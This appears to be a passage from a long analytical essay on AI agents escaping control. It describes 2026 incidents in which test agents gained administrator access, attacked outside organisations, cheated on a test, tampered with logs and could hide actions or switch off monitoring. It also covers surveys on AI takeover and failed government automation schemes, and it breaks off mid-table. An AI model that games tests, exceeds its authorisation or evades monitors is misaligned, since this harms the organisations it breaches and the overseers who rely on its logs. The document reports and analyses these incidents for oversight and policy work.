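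Stopping the agents took longer than finding them. OpenAI began shutting down the tests within hours, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and started rebuilding the affected computers. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the research model's family, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version. Ending the earlier runs also did not remove everything their agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found some of these leftovers and used them to regain administrator control.

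OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report the findings for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, puts the number of agents on the message board at about 1,200. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheat, and also tried to tamper with logs. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

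These agents were trying to score well on a test. Agents trying to avoid being switched off might be much harder to stop, and the July attack is weak evidence about how hard it would be.

### How long it took in other cases

Other organisations took longer to find out. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website, the portal for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack. The access took place on 18 June and the government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later, though OpenAI may have known sooner.

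Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as far back as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found similar behaviour in a simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's Astra model, with its cyber safeguards off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The institute could learn this safely because the targets were simulated and it was looking for this behaviour.

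| Case | When it happened | Who found out, and how quickly | Who could stop it, and what they stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over OpenAI's shared software | From 26 June | OpenAI's monitor, after a day | OpenAI let the run continue, then took the software down on 5 July |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI found its own role on 20 July | Hugging Face cut access; OpenAI stopped the tests and later the model |
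| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | The government, after 84 days | OpenAI controlled the agents; the government could respond only once it knew |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July, three to four months after the earliest case | Anthropic halted some tests and training |
| OpenAI research model reaches the internet | 20 September | OpenAI, apparently the same day | OpenAI stopped the run, then paused training of its most capable models |
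| UK AI Security Institute simulation | Reported 28 September | The testers, from their own runs | The testers controlled the whole simulation |

The September case probably happened on 20 September, which suggests that OpenAI had become much faster at noticing. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives the date as 2 September, more than two weeks before the pause, but this is probably a misprint. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's count of 11 days from the start of the pause to 1 October, and an earlier Press Trust of India report also gave 20 September.

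### What the companies stopped, and what it cost them

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and tests continued, while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

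In September, OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. They succeeded through previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI made repairs before it resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI also barred internet access during the training of these models.

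OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, because it judged that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in its place on 17 November, so by December the company was both training and releasing its most advanced models again.

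Anthropic's halts were narrower, and its model development continued during them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says the company stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These decisions took up the companies' resources. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing power for OpenAI's new monitoring at 20% during development. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*, relaying Reuters, reports that about a quarter of the engineers who run OpenAI's production systems moved to security work in August, though only one unnamed source gave that figure. OpenAI committed these resources while trying to raise money and competing with Anthropic for customers.

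These pauses are evidence against the claim that companies will always be unwilling to stop. But the pauses were short, the companies chose their length, and they came after the attack had publicly embarrassed OpenAI. A company that found a similar problem privately, in the week of a big launch, would be under less pressure to stop and would lose more by stopping.

It is less clear that the repairs were sufficient. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review, done earlier in the year, that found several weaknesses inside OpenAI. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California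 also says in its lawsuit that OpenAI reported finding in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

OpenAI gives a more reassuring account of its own tests, which found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, as quoted by ANI. This doesn't rule out routes that take some effort, and the agents in July had kept at their task for days. OpenAI had described the same persistence in another model that month, writing that it often kept looking for ways around a barrier, while earlier models stopped and went back to the user.

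### Stopping agents that a service depends on

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it. This was relatively easy because the model was an internal prototype with no customers, so shutting it down did not disrupt services people depend on, such as payroll or the supply of medicine.

An 11-day stop would be much worse for the retailer with the refund software, which receives 3,840 requests a day and would end up with a backlog of about 42,000. Customers can wait for refunds, but a hospital whose agents ordered its drugs would need a substitute on the first day. An older version of the same model might not work as the substitute, because the fault that forced the stop could affect the whole family. OpenAI evidently feared this when it stopped the derived models too. The hospital also could not cut off its agents'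 internet access, as OpenAI did, because agents that order drugs have to reach suppliers.

People are also slower to stop agents they depend on. Suppose a serious incident would do £10 million of damage. If stopping a test costs £50,000, it is worth stopping whenever the chance that an alert is serious exceeds 0.5%. If stopping the hospital's agents costs £2 million, the chance must exceed 20%. Staff who get an alert rarely know the chance that precisely, and with the higher threshold they would let many more doubtful cases run.

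OpenAI's staff let the run continue on 27 June, when they stood to lose only a test. The pressure to carry on would have been far greater with patients waiting. The hospital could reduce that pressure by making a stop less disruptive, for example by keeping a second supplier's system ready or having pharmacists regularly place some orders by hand.

### The cases nobody found

Somebody noticed each of the cases above, and there are almost certainly others that nobody has. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* adds that the company was searching about 50 petabytes of data and expected this to take months. The company described the Hugging Face attack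 as the most severe case it had identified so far.

TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that California's lawsuit alleges more than 80 losses of control during testing. This is consistent with the figure of 100, which is a count of organisations rather than occasions. The growing total doesn't show that agents were behaving worse, because OpenAI was looking much harder after July and would have found more cases even if the number of new ones had been falling.

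One way to estimate how many incidents remain undiscovered is to have two teams search the same records separately. Suppose the company's team finds 60 incidents and an outside team finds 20, of which 15 are also on the company's list. The company has caught three-quarters of what the outside team found. If it caught the same share of all incidents, there were 80. The two teams together found 65, so about 15 remain undiscovered.

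The true number would probably be higher, because an agent that hid its actions well enough to evade one team would be more likely to evade the other. Incidents that harm an outsider are also easier to find, since the victim has its own monitors and a strong reason to investigate. If agents do damage only inside the company that runs them, no outside victim like Hugging Face will alert the company.

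The outside team would need much more access than the public has. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should get, among other things, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models and try to reproduce the behaviour. OpenAI partly moved towards this in November, when it agreed to give four outside groups, including METR, access to internal models, monitoring systems and training data.

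One of the July investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. It could be the last because companies get better at preventing such attacks or because agents get better at concealing them, and for a while the public record would look the same in both cases.

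## Who expects AI to run itself, and how the belief enters government policy

The incidents of 2026 made loss of control front-page news, but many people had expected it for years. Surveys on the subject cover three questions that are easy to confuse: whether AI will be very capable, whether it will be in charge, and whether people want it to be in charge.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

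Since 2016, AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish research on AI. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

Respondents to an AI Impacts survey gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 56-year gap suggests that many respondents were reacting to the wording, and planning around either date would be unwise.

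AI Impacts asks survey respondents for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the 2023 survey. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. A small shift in opinion can move the median this much because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. Only 51% of the 2024 respondents, across three versions of the question, gave 10% or more, so the median would have been lower than 10% if a few in every hundred had answered 5% instead.

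Someone who expects a peaceful handover also has no clear way to answer. Two researchers who expect a future like the one in Asimov's story could disagree about whether to call it "severe". The question therefore measures fear of disaster better than it measures belief in step 3.

Other surveys use broad wording that covers influence as well as control. In a canvass of experts by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre at Elon University, 56% expected advanced AI to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all decisions. That answer could describe AI that works like a satnav, which influences most of a taxi driver's decisions about the route but leaves the driver free to ignore it.

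The same problem affects a question about step 1 in a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers from October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 26% thought AI could already improve itself recursively, and another 21% expected this within two years. The definition covered a system that *contributes* to a better successor, which can then continue with little human help. Respondents who focused on the first half of that definition were probably describing Ball's weak form of recursion, which already exists. Nearly 40% wanted work on the most advanced systems slowed, though the small sample gives that figure a margin of error of almost 10 percentage points.

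The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In the spring 2026 round, described in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected that if AI outdoes nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century, it will do so by 2050.

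The typical expert on this panel expects both very capable AI and governments that sometimes restrict it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a round held in May and June, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave a 75% chance by 2034. Some who expected it later argued that governments usually restrain deployment by regulating how people use a technology rather than by restricting its release.

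### What officials expect

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Most had worked in government, typically for about ten years. Their median estimate was a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years.

The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and I suspect people understood the question differently. An agent that escapes from a test for an afternoon is outside human control in one sense. If that counts, it already happened in the attack on Hugging Face. Someone who took the question to mean that people permanently lose the ability to stop AI might reasonably say 5%.

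Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked a question more useful for step 3: whether operators could detect that an agent had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour. About a quarter of respondents thought this difficult or impossible, but 48% answered that it depends entirely on implementation, which is largely up to the people who set up the system.

When asked which limits they would propose, 96% of the practitioners said that only people should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 56% wanted to prohibit machines from killing without human authorisation. Limits on AI in mass surveillance had the least support, at 52%.

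These figures don't represent American officials in general. The researchers recruited people through professional networks, which probably attracted those who already worried about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, supported the work.

### What the public expects, and what it wants

In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to become so advanced that people could no longer control it. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63% called it somewhat or very likely. This doesn't show that the public is more pessimistic than the experts, because "somewhat likely" may mean a 20% chance to one person and 60% to another.

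A year later, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans about particular risks. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Gradual dependence worries more people than extinction does, perhaps because many have already noticed it in themselves or their children.

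The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 American adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation. One respondent, a truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to threaten his job, said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Almost no citizen could control it alone, but a government could do a good deal by requiring a driver in every truck.

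Most people also distinguish between slowing AI and stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,051 American adults. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the country needed it to compete and had to develop it faster than China.

That month, Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France. According to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), 45% to 51% wanted a pause in developing more powerful systems, and 31% to 40% wanted development to continue. On average, 12% thought AI would "almost certainly" destroy humanity. Of the groups in these polls, this 12% comes closest to believing that the outcome is fixed. Comparing their views on a pause with everyone else's would be a simple first check on whether fatalism reduces support for restraint.

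The September polls followed a week of heavy news coverage in which researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future. Support for a pause may fall when the coverage dies down. But Americans were already worried about control in the YouGov poll eleven months earlier.

### Different conclusions from the same forecast

In July 2026, Elon Musk predicted that people would no longer be in charge in ten years. He used the argument from ability, saying that if AI is much further above people in intelligence than people are above chimpanzees, it is hard to imagine the chimpanzees in charge. According to Ada Derana, a Sri Lankan news site, he also said that he saw no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots, and that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it".

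Musk gives two reasons for continuing to develop AI, that nobody can stop it and that stopping would be unwise, but neither supports the other. If nobody can stop AI, it makes no difference whether stopping would be wise. The second reason also depends on the benefits outweighing the dangers. Musk expects "incredible abundance", but he puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. A person could accept his forecast and still want to stop AI if they could. Musk also owns a company that develops AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong.

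Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow improvements in their most advanced models when safeguards can't keep pace. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Musk replied "Dario is right". Musk did not strictly contradict himself, because slowing down is different from stopping, but a slowdown is worth supporting only if people's decisions can affect the momentum.

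Many people inside AI companies also expect step 1 and reject step 4. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* describes a statement signed by more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. The signatories think AI may soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, so they want governments to prepare the means to slow it and "buy time". The statement calls for restraint in developing AI and doesn't address restraint in deploying it.

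In contrast, the biophysicist Gregory Stock dismisses precautions as hopeless. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his book, Stock (2026) lists measures that researchers urged in 2023, such as isolating the computers on which companies develop AI, and writes that they "will obviously never happen". But in October 2026, OpenAI barred internet access during the training of its most capable models. One company adopting a limited version of one measure is modest progress, but it shows that Stock's "never" was too strong.

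### "No longer whether" in policy documents

The belief that AI will govern itself is rare in documents about AI in government. They commonly express a weaker belief, that agents are coming and so governments only have to decide how to use them. For example, PYMNTS, a trade publication, writes that the question is "no longer whether governments should deploy agents".

*The Agentic State* (2025), a paper led by Estonia's former chief information officer, Luukas Ilves, argues that agents will change nearly every part of public administration. It advises governments to redesign their work around agents instead of adding them to existing procedures. The Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024) proposes AI tools for civil servants and a digital assistant for citizens, but its case rests more on saving time and money than on inevitability. That case is easier to test because a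 government can measure whether the savings appear.

National strategies often also present AI as a competition between countries. Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) calls for the country to be an AI maker rather than an AI taker, and the American plan of the same year is subtitled *Winning the Race*. Both phrases imply that AI will arrive whatever a country does and that only the country's position is undecided.

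The OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, published in September 2026, is more cautious. It was written by a working group of officials from several governments and presents their views, not the OECD's. They think agents could be very valuable to public services but warn that the technology is developing faster than the rules and institutions needed to keep it safe. Because the group aims to work out what governing with agents should look like, it mostly assumes that governments will use them. But the officials don't expect agents to develop the same way in every country, so one government could let agents answer questions about benefits while another lets them decide claims.

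The weaker belief is partly right, because governments can't prevent all contact with AI agents. Amy Gleason, who runs the U.S. DOGE Service, a White House technology unit, spent months trying to recover wrongly withheld taxes from the city of Washington. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that she then gave the job to an AI agent. The agent found that the city was waiting for a utility bill, uploaded one and followed up by phone. The city had to deal with her agent even though it hadn't decided to use one itself.

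People's use of AI agents could force an office to automate some of its work. If 100,000 people each ask about their refund once a month, and their agents then start asking every day, the office will receive about 3 million queries a month and will probably need software to answer them. But the software can tell an agent that a refund is still pending without having the authority to refuse it, and staff can go on deciding whether to grant refunds.

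Even if AI agents in general are unavoidable, whether to use them remains an open question for each task. PYMNTS itself reports that half of 70 government functions are ready for agents now under a World Economic Forum framework, which leaves about 35 for which governments still have to decide whether to use them. PYMNTS also reports that over half of American federal agencies are planning trials of agents, while fewer than a third have a written procedure for shutting one down. An agency without such a procedure should ask whether it is ready to start a trial.

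### Adopt early, or refuse

People who expect capable AI agents give governments conflicting advice. Some say a government should adopt agents early, so that its staff learn how they work and it can influence how companies build them. Others say it should keep agents out of important decisions, because it would come to depend on them.

There is good evidence that governments lack AI expertise. Many of the practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed said the government has too few technical experts to judge AI for itself and so relies on vendors' claims. One thought the military that learns fastest would beat others even if its AI were slightly worse. Gleason similarly wants agencies to employ people who understand what contractors deliver, and contractors to leave those people able to run the service.

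But adopting agents doesn't necessarily teach anyone much. If a tax office pays a supplier to run its agents and sees only a monthly summary, its staff learn little, and those who used to do the work gradually leave. Staff need practice with agents to become skilled, but they can get it without giving the agents authority. The office could learn more by running the agents on 500 old cases for which it already knows the right answers and studying the mistakes, while its own staff still decide every new case.

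The argument about influence is stronger for large governments than for small ones. A government that buys software for a million employees can insist on complete records of what the agents do and the right to inspect them. A town council that rents the same model has almost no say in how the developer trains the next one.

A government's influence also tends to shrink after the purchase. Suppose an office pays £2 million a year for agents that process permits, and switching to a rival that charges the same would cost £10 million. Over a five-year contract, the supplier could charge almost £2 million a year more before leaving became cheaper. Early adoption gives a government influence mainly if it negotiates the right to leave before it needs it, and keeps the cost of leaving low.

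People who argue against ceding control to AI start from the same forecast. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that as AI automates more of society, "we are handing over more and more power to it". Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah argues in a Mail & Guardian opinion piece that because AI may come to improve itself, people must stay in charge of decisions that can kill people or destabilise societies. He also thinks nobody should allow AI to improve itself recursively until people can reliably limit its autonomy and computing resources.

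Refusing to use agents prevents dependence on them but doesn't guarantee that an office keeps its skills. A finance ministry can cut staff anyway, and some of those who remain may quietly use their own chatbots, which their managers can't monitor. After a few years, the office may have such a backlog that it buys agents in a hurry, with no one who knows how to test them. It would then be worse prepared than an office that had spent those years running trials.

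So the forecast that agents will be very capable doesn't settle whether a government should adopt them. The two camps disagree about whether staff who use agents gain or lose skill, and whether governments can leave a supplier once they depend on it. Better evidence on those points would help more than another prediction about when AI will surpass people.

### Does talk of inevitability change what people support?

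Critics think such language helps shape the future it describes. In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, and supported this with appeals to the country's past achievements and to international competition. Each government offered to lead the country towards its own version of that future. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that governments help bring these futures about, and lock them in, by putting money and policy behind them.

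The four versions of the future differed greatly, reflecting each country's politics, culture and economy. This counts against the stronger kind of inevitability. If four governments call AI inevitable but plan to use it in four different ways, they can mean at most that AI will arrive, and they must think they can still choose what to do with it.

It is reasonable to reply that governments should plan for what is likely, as flood planners do without being accused of fatalism. But a government's forecast about agents can affect how widely governments use them, whereas a flood planner's forecast has no effect on the rain. If 30 ministries each buy agents because they expect the other 29 to, their forecasts will all be correct, even if none of them had another reason to buy.

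A department that thinks there is an 80% chance that agents will be reliable enough to decide claims by 2030 needs more than a strategy for adopting them. It also needs a plan for the other 20%, such as keeping enough trained staff to decide claims without them.

Bareis and Katzenbach studied the wording of governments' AI strategies but not its effects. Governments might have spent just as much on AI without calling it inevitable, because they wanted economic growth or feared China. Apparently nobody has yet shown that believing AI will run itself, or that agents are inevitable, changes what officials or voters support.

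Telling officials that AI agents are certain to take over a task may make them more willing to accept it, while telling them that it is merely likely could make them resist. In the psychology paper *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons told some people that a lower speed limit was certain to come into force and others that it was likely but not certain. Compared with a third group who heard neither, the first group liked the new limit more and the second liked it less. The finding applies to officials only if people react to AI in the same way.

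But a speed limit is a small matter, and liking a policy is different from voting for it or spending money on it. The polls also show no obvious sign of resignation, since most Americans think AI is likely to escape human control and most also want the government to prevent that.

Researchers could test this directly by giving a random half of a sample an article that presents agents in government as inevitable, and the other half the same article with agents presented as a choice. They would then ask everyone whether a person should have to approve each refusal of a benefit claim. With 1,000 people in each half, a difference of about 5 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. Repeating the experiment with officials who buy software would be especially useful, because their decisions determine how many trained staff an office keeps.

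## What happened when governments handed decisions to software

In April 2026, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) set a target of moving half of its federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. The official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, presents this as a world first. Nobody knows yet how easily the UAE could reverse the change. But other governments have let simpler software make decisions about benefits, fraud and exam grades, and several later had to take those decisions back.

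### What agents decide, and what people still decide

Official descriptions of the UAE's target differ on how much the agents will decide. *Agentic AI for Government Services*, on the UAE government's portal, describes systems that will "make decisions and carry out authorised tasks". The strategy the cabinet approved in November refers to models "supported by" agents, according to the state news agency WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). Under that wording, a service might count towards the target if an agent only collected the documents and an official decided the case. Mohamed Roushdy, a finance company's technology chief quoted in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, thinks 50% is achievable in this weaker sense. He expects trust and accountability to hold back fully automated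 decisions in complex areas.

Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, says in Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI 'control tower' as agents set to run government services* that the government judged about 70% of its services suitable for some use of AI. It judged that mistakes in the other 30% would be too serious. To reach 50% of all services, it has to include about five in every seven of the suitable ones. More decisions can be automated in low-risk services, such as renewing some documents. Al Olama calls any decision by an agent that affects a person's livelihood "a red line", and says the institution that deploys an agent is responsible for the harm it does.

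That red line may be hard to apply. One of the first agents works on tax audits, and a wrong tax bill could ruin a small business. From March 2027, an assistant called Mira will help people with government services, initially including work permits, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). A foreign worker who is refused a permit loses his livelihood, so under Al Olama's rule an official should make every refusal.

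Every federal agent also has to connect to a "control tower", which logs its actions and reasoning so that people and other AI systems can audit them. Logs help officials find out what went wrong, but they don't stop an agent. McMullen, in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, argues that officials must also be able to withdraw an agent's authority instantly, and that governments need records they hold themselves. McMullen runs a company that sells such controls, but the Medicare portal incident supports the point about records, since Australia learned of it from OpenAI. If officials withdrew an agent's authority, somebody would still have to issue the permits. The UAE is training 80,000 federal employees in agentic AI, but that won't necessarily keep them practised at doing the work without it.

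Albania's AI minister is much less advanced than its publicity suggested. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama gave a chatbot called Diella the title of minister and a role in public procurement. According to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026), he said at the time that the government wasn't delegating final decisions to it. A year later, the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications had only just been written. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) adds that nobody had been named as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and that the opposition had taken this question to the Constitutional Court.

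People still award Albania's contracts, and prosecutors accuse some officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging them. There is no sign that anyone used Diella to do it. Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, but he now promises that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*. Manual checks can find fraud by the people who run the software as well as the software's mistakes.

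South Korea mostly uses AI to help people deal with the state rather than to make the state's decisions. 이's *AI에 "등본 발급해줘" 하면 끝* describes a pilot in which people ask for any of about 100 kinds of certificate in a chat window, prove their identity and receive the document. They can also book some 1,200 public sports halls and meeting rooms. A wider free service is due to launch on 15 December 2026. The Korea Times' *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (2026) reports that one of its three operators plans agents that handle identity checks, applications and payments. Issuing a certificate takes almost no judgement, because a person either is registered at an address or isn't. The published plans don't have agents decide whether an applicant deserves a disability payment, which takes far more judgement.

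In the United States, federal agencies are mostly still experimenting with AI agents. *From Adoption to Accountability* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of more than 200 federal technology executives by the research firm Market Connections. Just over half said their agencies were exploring agents or planning pilots, 22% were running a pilot, and 15% had at least partly deployed agents. While 77% called oversight frameworks essential, only 20% to 30% had them, and 29% had a written procedure for shutting an agent down. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing agents, paid for the survey and benefits if agencies feel unprepared.

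The executives' stated rules leave important decisions with people. GovExec's *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger* (2026) reports that, for benefit claims and agency finances, 78% said a person must formally approve high-risk actions. For low-risk work, more than 90% preferred occasional checks. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) reports that AI agents process requests at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and that their supplier, Salesforce, has promised the agents won't pay out money or make final decisions.

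These rules may be hard to maintain with fewer staff. An official who oversees technology at several transport agencies told a conference that people would have to leave the loop for some uses. FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* reports that one of his agencies carries out about 500,000 inspections a year in an industry with some 7 million drivers. At the Department of Agriculture, another official called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" after cuts to staff and contractors. FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* reports that he still wants AI agents to have minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. Officials at other agencies want to keep people in the loop. If any of these offices hands authority to AI, it will be because too few people are left to approve decisions, not because anyone proposed it on principle.

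### What automation has done well

Software has clear advantages when the right answer is in the records and a mistake is easy to correct. Since 2019, Estonia has used its population register to offer families their benefits after a birth without waiting for them to apply, so fewer parents miss out because they didn't know the rules. If the software offers a payment by mistake, an official can usually correct it without ruining anyone.

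Some of the larger claims are doubtful. PYMNTS credits AI agents in Virginia with finding more than $1.4 billion in annual savings. But when Virginia ordered its AI review of regulations in July 2025, it already claimed more than $1.2 billion a year from cutting regulation by ordinary means. The agents can therefore account for only a small part of the total.

The best-known failures came when software took something away from people, such as money, a grade or their good name.

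### Five systems that governments had to abandon

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. The tax office knew what each person earned in a year, but benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

A student might receive a benefit for half the year while earning nothing, then work for the other half at A$2,000 a fortnight. The software averages her A$26,000 over the whole year, which comes to A$1,000 a fortnight. If her benefit should fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 a fortnight, the software calculates that she was overpaid by A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights she received it, and she is billed A$5,200. She has to find old payslips to prove that she owes nothing, because the scheme made recipients disprove their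 debts.

Robodebt began as a pilot in 2015 and ran until November 2019, when the government conceded a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato, a welfare recipient, had brought with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law.

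Michigan's MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) handled unemployment benefits. If a claimant and her employer gave different information, the system could treat the difference as fraud. It sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as a sign of guilt. It also sometimes spread earnings evenly over several weeks, much as Robodebt did. Claimants found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

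Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS made 40,195 fraud findings without any human involvement, and the state later found that 85% were wrong. Staff had some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. That makes about 44,000 false findings. The agency stopped the fully automated findings four months after claimants and the car workers' union sued it.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. Software was only part of the cause. Officials and judges read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €12,000 but couldn't document €300 of her costs might have to repay all of it. From 2013, a statistical model also scored applications for risk, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International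 found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they couldn't see why an application had received a high score.

The harsh recoveries went on for more than a decade, until about 2019. A lawyer for some of the parents, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and two persistent members of parliament exposed the affair, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The compensation scheme has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims.

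The Dutch state also had a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication), which combined records on work, tax, housing and benefits to pick out people in selected neighbourhoods for fraud investigations. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the government wouldn't disclose how the model worked, so nobody could check it. The government didn't appeal. The ruling is unusual because the court acted before there was a scandal, and there is no reliable count of the people SyRI harmed.

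England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, after the pandemic closed schools and the government cancelled exams. Teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. For larger classes, the algorithm largely ignored the predictions and distributed grades according to the school's past results, adjusted for students' earlier attainment. If one student in 20 at a school usually failed chemistry, the student ranked last in a class of 20 was likely to fail, even if her teacher had predicted a D. Teachers' predictions counted for more in small classes, which are more common in private schools.

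The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the teachers' predicted grades for A-levels, the exams that decide university places. Students received the results on 13 August. After protests, the education secretary and Ofqual scrapped the algorithm's grades on 17 August.

| System | Source of the error | Known harm | How long it ran | Who ended it |
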